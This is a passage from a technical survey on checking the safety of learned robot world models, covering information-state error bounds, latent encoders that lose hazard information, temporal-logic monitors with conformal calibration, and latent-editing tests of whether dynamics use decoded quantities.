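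A planner that relied on this forecaster would treat gentle braking as a way to prevent crashes. If it braked gently in the faster car, the car would hit the wall at about 17 m/s instead of 14. If the driver had instead chosen how hard to brake at random, half of the cars would have crashed under either choice. The first forecaster's loss would then be 1 bit, adding the history would reduce it to zero, and the test would correctly reject the latent.

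*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model covering only part of the observations can treat a cause of an action as one of its effects if the omitted observations influenced the recorded actions. It also describes a family of partial models that provably avoids this error. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that a model with this error can fail when the policy changes, for example when a planner takes over from a human driver.

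Researchers can avoid this by randomising some actions during data collection. Where that is too dangerous, they can use a simulator to restart from the same state under several plans. They can also give the forecaster whatever information the driver used, but they rarely know everything a human driver used.

### Belief states and information states

For predicates on the physical state, the belief state is always a sufficient summary of the history. It gives the probability of each possible physical state given everything observed so far. For an opaque bottle that might contain rice, it would include the probability that the bottle is full. The probability of a spill is the average of the spill probabilities from each physical state under the planned actions, weighted by the belief state. Knowing the full history as well would not improve this forecast at any horizon. However, computing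 a belief state requires a model of the physical system, and world models are learned because no such model is available.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define a less demanding summary. An information state has to meet two conditions:

- It predicts the expected reward of the next action as well as the history does.
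- It predicts the distribution of its own next value as well as the history does.

To apply this to safety, let the reward be −1 when the robot fails and 0 otherwise. Under the first condition, the latent then gives the correct chance of failure at the next step. Under the second, it also gives the distribution of the next latent. Applying both conditions one step at a time therefore gives the chance of failure at every later step.

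An information state can leave out anything that affects neither the reward nor the state's own future, such as a television flickering behind a delivery robot. It can also leave out a hazard if the reward measures only the task. For example, a latent that perfectly predicts how far the robot will travel may contain no information about what the robot knocks over.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, point out that a latent that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly. If every observation shows the full physical state, a latent from which a decoder can reconstruct the current observation meets all the conditions they study. This no longer holds when observations are partial, as with a single image of a moving car.

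### How approximation errors add up

A trained latent will meet the two conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in its predicted chance of failure at the next step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability it assigns to any set of next latents. Subramanian and colleagues prove a general bound on the resulting error in the value function. If failure can count only once in a run of T steps, the bound implies that

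error in the lowest achievable chance of failure ≤ Tε + (T − 1)δ.

A policy computed from the latent may fail more often than the best possible policy by up to twice this amount. Suppose ε and δ are both 0.1%, and the robot acts 15 times a second. After 50 steps, or just over three seconds, the estimated chance of failure may be off by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the policy's actual chance of failure may be up to 19.8 points higher than the best policy's.

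The two errors must also stay within ε and δ for every history and action. A held-out loss measures an average over the recorded histories and actions, so a low loss does not establish ε or δ. A rare history with a large error can invalidate the bound without noticeably raising the average.

A worst-case proof also can't rely on averages over possible outcomes. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) uses sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. It compares the costs and next summaries possible given the history with those possible given only the current summary. Every outcome in either set must lie within ε of some outcome in the other. If the cost is the negative of the safety margin, no possible next step is more than ε worse than the worst one possible given the summary.

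### Models whose labels must match the real ones

Formal verification relies on bisimulation, a stricter relation between states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "unsafe", and if each action in both states gives the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. If an encoder merged only bisimilar states, a safety property proved for the latent model would also hold for the real system.

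Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, train latent models with this aim. They compress a control policy and its environment into a model with between 512 and 16,384 discrete latent states, then compute the chance of failure in that model. Their guarantees assume that each latent state has the same labels as every physical state mapped to it. To meet this assumption, they reserve some bits of the latent and copy the true labels into them.

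Copying the labels makes the current predicate decodable by construction, but it requires true labels whenever the encoder runs. A simulator provides them, while a robot heating wax would need a thermometer. If a probe supplied the labels instead, even 99% accuracy would not satisfy the assumption.

The labels cover only the present, so the guarantee also depends on how well the latent model predicts transitions. Let L_R be the average error in reward and L_P the average distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next latent. The average bisimulation distance between a physical state and its latent is then at most

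(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ is a discount factor that gives later events less weight. This distance limits how far the discounted chance of failure in the latent model can be from the real one.

The bound is very loose at the experimental settings. For a simulated pole balancing on a cart, the latent model gave a discounted failure probability of 3.2%. With γ = 0.99, L_R at most 0.005 and L_P at most 0.40, the formula allows a difference of about 40, although two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The other four environments also give values well above 1. But the compressed policies performed about as well as the originals when Delgrange and colleagues ran them in the real environments, which is better evidence than the formula provides.

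The averages also apply only to the states that the compressed policy visits. A second bound covers any two states that share a latent, but it grows as the policy visits those states less often, and a good policy rarely visits failure states.

### Perfect self-prediction without the hazard

A constant latent is easy to spot, and JEPAs include a loss term that prevents it. A two-coordinate example from Toso and colleagues shows how an encoder can satisfy this term and predict its own next latent perfectly, yet still drop every unstable direction. After a change of axes, the coordinates follow

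u′ = 1.25u + a and s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a,

where a is the action and the prime marks the next step. Without correction, u grows by a quarter at each step, while s shrinks.

Suppose the encoder stores only z = s/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of s. The next latent is then exactly 0.85z + (0.6/σ)a, so a linear dynamics model predicts it without error. If s is normally distributed, z has a standard normal distribution, which minimizes the loss term against collapse. Both parts of the training loss are then at their minimum, even though the latent contains no record of u.

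The same construction works in higher dimensions. If s is a vector that evolves as s′ = A_s s + B_s a, without depending on u, the encoder can store z = Fs for a suitable invertible matrix F. The next latent is then F A_s F⁻¹ z + F B_s a, again with no error.

Suppose the safety predicate requires u to stay between −1 and 1, and two systems start with the same s but with u = 0 and u = 0.01. Their latents are equal, so any controller that uses only the latents gives both systems the same action, and the latents stay equal at every later step. The difference in u is 0.01 × 1.25ⁿ after n steps. It exceeds 2 at step 24, so at least one system is outside the limits at that step, whatever the controller does.

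Toso and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems that actions can stabilise. A controller that uses only the latents can stabilise such a system if and only if every direction in the state space that does not decay by itself can be detected from the latents over time.

The construction shows that the loss permits such an encoder, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. In an experiment on the two-coordinate system, starting states varied 30 times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one, because a policy that avoids failure rarely strays far in an unstable direction. A model with a one-number latent learned a direction far from the unstable one, and the controller built on it failed. Collecting data carefully can therefore produce an encoder that leaves out information about a hazard, just as careful driving produced poor training data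 for a safety filter.

### Reconstructing the actions

To prevent this loss, Toso and colleagues train an extra network to reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latents. In a linear system, the last latent is the sum of a part set by the starting state and a part set by the actions. If a linear decoder recovers every action exactly, different action sequences must lead to different last latents. The encoder then cannot have dropped any direction that the actions can reach within the sequence.

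In the two-coordinate example, reconstructing one action at a time would not make the encoder keep u, because s and s′ are enough to compute a = (s′ − 0.85s)/0.6. After two steps, s becomes 0.7225s + 0.51a₁ + 0.6a₂, and the encoder cannot recover both actions from the starting and final values of s alone. To reconstruct both, it must also keep the second coordinate, u.

Longer sequences also favour unstable directions when reconstruction is only approximate, because the effect of an early action on u keeps growing while its effect on s fades. The proof again requires that, from almost every starting state, the recorded action sequences can vary freely in every direction. Three-quarters of the training runs for the cart and pole used random forces or none.

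The table gives success rates for keeping the pole upright over ten trials, with one trained model per row. The linear controller uses the model's behaviour near the upright position. The two planners search for a sequence of actions by running the model forward, and replan as the cart moves.

| Training loss | Linear controller | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | 0% | 100% | 90% |
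| Multi-step prediction | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column matches the theory, but the other two suggest a different cause. If the latents had lost all information about the pole's unstable motion, the planners should have failed too, and Toso and colleagues accept that these latents kept enough information for replanning. The linear controller probably failed because the model behaved incorrectly near the upright position, which is a fault in how the model represents and uses the information. A forecasting test on the latents would help distinguish these explanations.

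Action reconstruction made more difference in a harder task. A simulated two-legged robot covered an average of 9.15 m using the model trained with action reconstruction, compared with 0.06 m and 0.66 m using the two models trained without it. With a planner that used the true simulator, the robot averaged 14.43 m.

Training a latent to reconstruct actions does not ensure that it keeps information about things the robot cannot influence. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that a latent can be as informative as possible about past actions and still be inadequate for choosing good ones. Requiring it to predict the current reward as well does not solve the problem, because two states can have the same current reward and reveal the action equally well, yet lead to different rewards under the same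 action.

The same argument applies to safety labels. A car's latent could hold enough information to reconstruct every turn of the wheel and decode "no collision now", but none about a pedestrian about to step into the road. This is consistent with the maze experiment, in which action reconstruction did little to preserve the block's position.

Rakelly and colleagues find one sufficient objective, assuming that observations reveal the full physical state. It maximises the information that the current latent and action carry about the next latent. An encoder can achieve low prediction error by dropping predictable content, but doing so reduces this information, so low prediction error is a weaker requirement. The objective must include the action. In a four-state example, an encoder trained without the action could merge two states that needed different actions, and the resulting policy earned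 half the best possible return.

### The rice-pouring experiment

The rice experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the gap between recognising a failure and forecasting one on a real robot. They recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements with an opaque bottle, half of them with the bottle empty. One world model received only camera images, while the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

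A linear probe on the encoded camera images recovered almost all the information about whether rice had spilled, with a normalised score of 0.962. Touch alone scored 0.221. Adding touch to the camera raised the score only to 0.968, so a team choosing sensors by this measure would have left the touch sensor out.

The forecasts suggest the opposite. In the 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave more than half of the spill-causing action sequences a failure probability below 0.2, while the model with touch did so for only one. The touch sensor presumably helped because a full bottle feels different from an empty one before any rice comes out.

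Missing information may not fully explain why the camera-only model underestimated the chance of a spill. Half the bottles in the training data were empty, so a model that could not tell full bottles from empty ones should have predicted about a 50% chance of a spill for a tilt that always empties a full bottle. Uncertainty about exactly when the rice would fall could lower that figure, but Kim and colleagues also describe the predictions as miscalibrated.

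The average scores on held-out recordings hardly showed the problem. The models received three steps of history and forecast the outcome over 16 steps.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all forecasts | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Unsafe outcomes missed, all forecasts | about 6% | about 6% |
| F1, forecasts on which the models disagreed | 0 | 0.738 |
| Poured from a full bottle, after calibration | 14% | 14% |
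| Poured from an empty bottle, after calibration | 18% | 60% |

The published rates imply that the models disagreed on only about 1% of forecasts, so these cases barely affect the averages. This F1 treats "safe" as the outcome to detect, so the camera-only model's score of 0 means it got none of the safe outcomes right. It still correctly predicted an unsafe outcome in about a quarter of the disagreements. It missed 61% of the unsafe outcomes in this group, compared with 39% for the model with touch.

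Many of the other forecasts were probably easy, because the bottle was upright or the rice was already on the plate. A more informative score would use only forecasts that start before any spill and include a planned tilt steep enough to cause one. The test would also need the third forecaster, which also receives touch readings, because the camera history may be no more informative than the latent.

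Kim and colleagues then used the 50 spills for conformal calibration, aiming to let through at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The camera-only controller had to reject any sequence with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, while the controller with touch could accept any sequence below 24%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both controllers poured 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the controller with touch poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only controller in 18%. Calibration made the camera-only controller about as safe as the one with touch, but by making it refuse most pours whether or not the bottle held rice.

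## Reading temporal-logic specifications from latent trajectories

The tests so far check a condition at one moment, either now or a set number of steps ahead. Many safety requirements also depend on order and timing. A robot may have to lift a pan within two steps of the wax getting hot, or keep a bottle upright until it is over a plate. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic. To check one with a world model, they read the relevant quantities from every latent in a trajectory and combine the readings, along with their errors, into one verdict.

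### Formulas and robustness scores

Signal temporal logic builds formulas from atomic predicates, which are conditions on the state at one moment. In the version used by Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, each atomic predicate has a function h and is true when h(x) is zero or more, like the safety margin. "Not", "and" and "or" combine conditions at one moment. Three more operators cover a stretch of time:

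- "Always φ" is true if φ holds at every step.
- "Eventually φ" is true if φ holds at one or more steps.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.

The bottle requirement, for example, is "upright until over the plate". Each operator can carry a time limit, such as "eventually, within two steps".

A robustness score measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it.

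| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h(x) |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the lowest score of φ at any step |
| eventually φ | the highest score of φ at any step |
| φ until ψ | the highest value, over steps s, of min{score of ψ at s, lowest score of φ before s} |

The requirement that wax stay at or below 72°C becomes

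always (72 − T ≥ 0).

If the wax temperatures over four steps are 68, 70, 71 and 69°C, the margins below the limit are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The score is the smallest margin, 1.

A second requirement is that whenever the wax is above 70°C, the pan must be at least 5 cm above the hotplate within two steps:

always [ (T > 70) implies eventually, within two steps, (height − 5 ≥ 0) ].

"A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the score at each step is the larger of 70 − T and the best value of height − 5 over that step and the next two. Suppose the temperatures are 69, 71, 71 and 69°C, and the pan's heights are 0, 0, 3 and 8 cm, staying at 8 cm afterwards. The scores at the four steps are 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the formula's score is 1, the lowest of these. The scores mix degrees with centimetres, so engineers need to rescale the predicates before comparing scores.

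### How read-out errors combine

Suppose a robot faces a hazard at each of 100 steps, and the probe has a 1% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 1%. A probe's errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames, so the true figure usually lies between 1% and 63%. The union bound, which adds the probabilities, holds however the errors are related, but here it gives 100 × 1% = 100%, which is no guarantee.

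Whether a single read-out error changes the verdict depends on the formula. "Always safe" is false if the read-out flags any step as unsafe, so the monitor misses a 30-step spill only if the read-out misses all 30 steps. But false alarms accumulate over a run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would reject 63% of safe 100-step runs. "Eventually lifted" is prone to false passes instead, because one false "lifted" reading makes it true. At the same 1% rate, the monitor would pass 63% of 100-step runs in which the pan never left the hotplate.

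Errors in the margins themselves do not build up over time. If the read-out estimates every margin to within ε at every step, the formula's score is also within ε of its true value, however long the trajectory is.

To prove this, let a₁, …, aₙ be the true values and b₁, …, bₙ the readings, each within ε of its true value. Let aⱼ be the smallest true value. Then

min b ≤ bⱼ ≤ aⱼ + ε = min a + ε.

Swapping a and b gives min a ≤ min b + ε, so the two minima differ by at most ε. The same argument works for maxima, starting from the largest value. Negation changes the sign of both numbers and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Every formula is built from these three operations ("until" is a maximum of minima), so the error never exceeds ε.

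A monitor that accepts a trajectory only when its score is above ε never accepts a trajectory that violates the specification. If the probe estimates the wax temperature to within 1.5°C, a score of 1 on the first requirement is too low for the monitor to accept.

*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) generalises this idea to predicates with separate lower and upper bounds, and computes lower and upper bounds on the formula's score. According to *pacSTL* (2025), the resulting interval can contain both negative and positive values, in which case the verdict is neither true nor false.

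The error bound ε on each margin has to hold at every step. If a probe's error stays within ε at 99% of steps and errors are independent, the error exceeds ε at least once in 63% of 100-step trajectories. For imagined latents, ε also has to cover the drift at the last step of the rollout.

### Negation reverses the dangerous error

Subtracting a correction from a probe's reading guards against overestimating a safety margin, but in the second wax requirement it can make a monitor miss a violation. Suppose the wax is at 71°C and the pan stays on the hotplate. The predicate "hot" has the function T − 70, which the probe correctly reads as 1. Subtracting 2 for caution gives −1, so the monitor treats the wax as cool and accepts the trajectory. Adding 2 gives 3, and the monitor correctly finds a violation.

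The correction has to change direction because "implies" contains an implicit negation that applies to "hot". If a predicate's value lies between a and b, the value of its negation lies between −b and −a, so a cautious reading of "not hot" needs the upper bound on "hot". In general, a predicate under an even number of negations needs a lower bound, and one under an odd number needs an upper bound.

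Lindemann and colleagues avoid counting by rewriting the formula without negations, which is always possible. "Not (T > 70)" becomes the predicate 70 − T ≥ 0, and every predicate then needs only a lower bound. The physical quantity may still need both an upper and a lower bound. If the wax must stay below 72°C but eventually exceed 60°C, the first condition needs an upper bound on the temperature and the second needs a lower bound, so one-sided calibration has to be done twice.

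### Three ways to judge a whole trajectory

| Procedure | Labels | If the formula changes | What it reveals about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe each predicate at each step, then evaluate the formula | One per predicate per step | Reuse the probes | The predicate and the step |
| Train one read-out for the whole formula | One per trajectory | Retrain | Only the verdict |
| Calibrate the trajectory's score conformally | One true score per calibration trajectory | Recompute the threshold | Whatever the underlying read-out reveals |

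*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors in individual predicates affect a planner. A simulated arm pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre cell was usually forbidden. The rules were written in a legal logic instead of signal temporal logic, but their inputs came from probes on DINO-WM's latents. The planner discarded any push that the probes predicted would break a rule.

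The cube followed the rules in 64.7% of 400 runs, compared with about 11% when the planner did not use them. Replacing the probe readings with the true positions raised this to 93%, so errors in the world model and the probes lowered the success rate by about 28 points. One rule required the cube to leave the centre cell whenever it was there. This rule was triggered 129 times, including 68 when the cube was not in the centre cell.

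The average position error was only 3.1 cm, in cells 13.3 cm wide. When Waldner and colleagues added a 4 cm margin around the cube in the planner's check, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the cube reached its goal more often. The margin works like the ε above. It cannot cover every error, because the largest 1% were 19 cm or more, which is wider than a cell.

The wording of the rule mattered about as much as perception. Rescoring the same runs on the centre-cell rule alone gave 94.8% compliance if only the cube's centre had to stay out of the cell, and 65.5% if its whole footprint did.

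The second procedure trains a single classifier on the whole sequence of latents to predict whether the real trajectory satisfied the formula. The classifier can learn to discount clustered errors, and its error rate is the error rate of the verdict. But 100 recordings of 100 steps each provide only 100 labels, whereas labeling each step would provide 10,000. Many violations may also look alike for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

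*Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (2026) suggests, as a compromise for future work, that a model could learn to predict the next state of an automaton from its current state, the environment and the action. The automaton is a small machine built from the formula, and its state records progress so far, such as "hot, one step left to lift the pan". This would give the model a target at every step without requiring it to predict the whole scene, but the paper has not tested the idea.

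Labels on whole trajectories can also teach an encoder what holds at each step, if someone supplies enough rules. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a game where an agent must press a button to open a door and avoid lava on the way to a goal. Training combined trajectory labels, such as "the agent eventually steps on lava", with complete temporal rules for the game. The encoder located every object with an F1 of 0.98 when trained on 50 trajectories and 1.00 when trained on 200 or more.

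This result depended on blocking a shortcut. Under one rule, an agent that tries to move right and stays put must have a wall on its right. An encoder can satisfy that rule by reporting no agent anywhere. When this shortcut was not blocked, F1 was between 0.15 and 0.25. Training directly on minima and maxima also failed, with F1 around 0.2, probably because each update then affects only the step that determines the score. A score that is good for judging trajectories can therefore be a poor training objective. Andreoni and colleagues trained with products instead.

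They also fitted a linear probe to the latents of a modified LeWM, using true labels for every step. The probe was perfect on encoded latents. After 40 imagined steps, its F1 for the agent and the door had fallen to 0.86 with 3,200 training trajectories and 0.57 with 50, while its F1 for objects that never move was still 1.00. With 3,200 trajectories, the average F1 over all objects was 0.95, which hides the errors on the agent and the door, the objects that a formula about motion depends on.

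**Calibrating the trajectory's score.** Lindemann and colleagues apply conformal calibration to the score of the whole formula:

1. For each held-out trajectory, compute the score from the predicted states and the score from the true states.
2. Subtract the true score from the predicted one to get the overestimate.
3. Use these overestimates to set a threshold C that a new trajectory's overestimate exceeds with probability at most δ.
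4. Accept a new trajectory only if its predicted score is above C.

Each trajectory contributes one error, however many steps it has, so nothing accumulates.

An alternative to calibrating the score directly is to calibrate the predicted state at each step and then take the worst case. With H steps, the union bound allows each step an error rate of only δ/H. For δ = 5% and 200 steps, the rate per step is 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration trajectories. Calibrating the score directly requires 19, but the per-step method shows which part of the formula is at risk.

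A simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. After calibration on 5,680 flights, the overestimate stayed within C in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the 95% target. Every flight that either method accepted met the requirement, but the per-step method gave more cautious scores. For a simulated car, 200 calibration drives were too few for the per-step method, so only the score was calibrated.

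Their predictor forecast physical states from earlier physical states. To apply the method to a world model, a team could compute the predicted score from probe readings on imagined latents, and the true score from the actual trajectory under the same actions. C would then cover the combined error of the probe and the learned dynamics.

The guarantee limits the share of all trajectories that the monitor accepts even though they violate the specification. If δ is 5% and the monitor accepts only 10% of trajectories, up to half of the accepted ones could be violations. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of many plans also breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

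### Embedding Temporal Logic

All three procedures need someone to define the predicates and label examples. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) proposed using reference images instead. Its Embedding Temporal Logic replaces each atomic predicate with a distance in latent space. For example, "near the fire" becomes "the current latent is within ε of the latent of a picture of the fire". The paper used the resulting scores to choose between imagined plans.

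*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns the logic into a monitor and compares it with ground truth. One example checks "always, the object is not grasped" over four frames. The distances to the nearest reference image of an ungrasped object are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The margins below the threshold are therefore about 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The formula's score is the lowest margin, which is negative, so the monitor reports a violation at the last frame, where the gripper does hold the object. The third frame passed by only 0.006, so a slightly larger distance there would have triggered the alarm one frame early.

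Setting the threshold still requires labelled recordings, either to find the value with the best F1 or to use conformal calibration. For the conformal method, Kapoor and colleagues find the largest distance among the frames where the predicate holds in each calibration recording. They then choose a threshold that has at least a 90% probability of being at least as large as this distance in a new recording. When it is, the monitor recognises every frame in that recording where the predicate holds, so the guarantee does not weaken with each extra step.

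They tested both thresholds on 100 trajectories of a simulated car, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Agreement with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At goal A | Best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| At goal A | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| In hazard zone C | Best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| In hazard zone C | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |

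Recall is the share of frames where the predicate is true that the monitor detects, and precision is the share of its positive readings that are correct. The agreement figures overstate how well the monitor works. The published rates imply that the car was at goal A in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always answered "no" would be right about 95% of the time.

The conformal threshold favours recall, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as the safety-oriented choice. That description is right for "never enter C", where missing a frame can mean missing a hazard, but the threshold made almost no difference there. For "eventually reach A", the dangerous error is reporting that A has been reached when it has not, and the conformal threshold made this error more common. If A meant "the pan has been lifted", this calibration would have made the monitor less safe.

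Their tests of longer formulas are also weaker than they appear. The monitor detected "A, then later B" perfectly in the car simulation, and it detected "hold the object, then release it" in all 15 test episodes of real robot recordings. But in the robot recordings, its "released" predicate had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.16, and matched the true label in only 16% of frames, which means it labelled nearly every frame "released". All of the episodes had been selected because they contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always output "yes" would also have scored 100%. A fair test needs to include episodes in which the robot never releases the object.

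The monitor did better on a separate set of five more varied real tasks, with an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. It got the order right in four of the five and wrong in an episode whose phases had overlapping latents.

Waldner and colleagues object that distances move the problem of connecting symbols to the world without solving it. A distance is in effect a very restricted probe because it weighs the latent's coordinates in a fixed way, so it can miss information that a linear probe would find.

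### Proving a formula on regions of the latent space

Calibration limits how often a monitor is wrong. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) aim instead for a proof that covers every state in a region. Their basic requirement is that the system reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe regions until then, and they show how to extend the method to other temporal formulas.

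They restrict the encoder before training it. It must be a convex function with strictly increasing activations and full-rank weights. These limits ensure that each fiber is a connected set, and they make it practical to find where a region of physical states ends up in the latent space. The proof then has four steps:

1. Sample states from each unsafe region, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the results, and enlarge it until it contains the whole encoded region with high confidence.
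2. Mark a latent as "goal" only if no reachable state outside the goal could produce it.
3. Divide the latent space into cells, and link each cell to every cell that the system might enter next.
4. Find the cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

The first two steps follow the rule about negation. The requirement negates "unsafe", so the unsafe region must be overestimated and the goal region underestimated.

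The third step has to allow for lost information, because one latent can represent many physical states and so its successor is a set of latents. Reed and colleagues bound this set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies error bounds as well as predictions. If a cell passes the fourth step, every physical state in the domain that the encoder maps to that cell satisfies the formula, with a stated confidence of at least 99.99%.

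| System | Dimensions | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 to 2 | 99.999% |
| The same system with redundant measurements | 6 to 2 | 100% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 6 to 2 | 47% |
| Robot steered by a neural network | 26 to 2 | 48% |

The 26 dimensions are the robot's position and 24 range readings. The whole procedure took just under two hours, most of it spent computing the links between cells. For the six-dimensional system without an obstacle, a comparable analysis in the original space ran for 51 minutes and could verify only that states already in the goal had reached it.

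The unverified half of the robot's latent space may include safe states. Reed and colleagues show two runs that start in the same cell near an obstacle, one of which succeeds and one of which fails, so no proof can hold for the whole cell. Smaller cells would help only if the two starting states have different latents.

The guarantee requires a deterministic system, dynamics that satisfy a known smoothness limit, and enough data to learn an accurate model. The encoder also receives the full physical state, including the robot's position, whereas the encoders in the wax and maze experiments worked largely from camera images. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that convexity limits what the latent can express, and that handling noise and designing a controller, rather than checking an existing one, are still open problems.

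## Testing whether the dynamics use the decoded information

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1 m/s towards a box 3 m ahead. Its encoder stores the positions of both the robot and the box, but the dynamics model predicts that the robot moves forward 1 m every second, whether or not a box is in the way. A probe can then decode the box's position even though the predicted motion does not depend on it.

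A four-second rollout puts the robot 1 m beyond the box, although the real robot would have hit the box after three seconds. A filter that checks only the last latent would place the robot in clear space. A filter that checks every latent might detect when the robot and box overlap, but its failure classifier was trained on real images, which never show a robot and a box in the same place. An alarm based on the current latent still works because it does not use the dynamics. It can sound whenever the encoded distance to the box falls below half a metre.

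Ordinary training data can cause this fault. If the operator always steered around boxes, a model that ignores boxes will predict every recorded trajectory correctly. *Do-JEPA* (2026) notes more generally that a latent model can fit its recordings by attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and that its prediction error will not show this. Probe scores will not show it either. In one simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the exact state of a cart and pole as the latent and added noise to the predicted transitions. The probe's R² stayed at 1 while the planner's reward fell.

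### Editing the latent

To test for use, the researcher changes the decoded quantity and checks whether the predicted future changes as the real one would:

1. Choose a starting state and a change to it, such as raising a car's speed from 10 to 12 m/s.
2. Make the change in a simulator, run a fixed sequence of actions and record the outcome.
3. Encode observations of the changed state and run the dynamics from that latent under the same actions. If this prediction is already wrong, the fault may lie in the encoder or the dynamics, and a latent edit will be hard to interpret.
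4. Return to the original latent, edit only the decoded quantity, and run the dynamics again without new observations.
5. Compare the predicted outcome with the simulator's.

If the car brakes at 5 m/s², the extra speed moves its stopping point 4.4 m further on. Dividing the change in the predicted stopping point by 4.4 m gives a score of 1 if the dynamics respond correctly, 0 if the speed has no effect, and a negative number if they respond in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found a wrong-direction response in a model that predicted longer glides as drag increased.

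There are three common ways to make the edit in step 4. Suppose a linear probe estimates the quantity as w·z + b, where the latents z have mean zero. One is to move z along w, which produces a given change in the estimate with the smallest possible change to z.

| Edit | New latent | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the reading by Δ | z + Δw/‖w‖² | The old reading plus Δ |
| Erase the reading | z − (w·z)w/‖w‖² | b, the average value |
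| Swap in the reading from another state's latent s | z + (w·s − w·z)w/‖w‖² | The reading for s |

A simulator can reproduce a shift or a swap but not an erasure, because every car has a speed. For an erasure, the researcher instead checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a linear classifier, remove the directions it uses, and repeat on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the resulting vectors.

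One experiment tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that probes decode by erasing that information from its internal representations. A probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and erasing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe also found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure caused.

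The result for phrase starts is less clear when BERT has to predict hidden words, as it did in training. Erasing phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. In a world model, the method would remove only what a linear classifier can find, so nonlinear dynamics might still use whatever information remains. The method also has trouble testing a property that many directions encode. Erasing grammatical relations took 738 directions and cut accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%.

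### Controls

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No edit | The original rollout was already close enough to pass |
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance would have had the same effect |
| The same edit applied to the wrong object | The model responds to a general sign of change |
| Distance from the edited latent to real latents | The edit produced a latent the model never meets |
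| Probes for other quantities, before and after | The edit changed something else as well |

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even swapping coordinates between two real latents can produce an unrealistic one. Suppose all real latents lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also construct networks in which such a latent activates a pathway that real inputs never use, yet produces exactly the output the researcher expected. The test then appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

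An unusual latent can be harmless, since the unusual part may not affect later layers. The researcher can compare each edited latent's distance to its nearest real latents with the usual distance between neighbouring real latents. Encoding observations of the changed state, as in step 3, avoids unusual latents if the observations are realistic, but may change several quantities at once.

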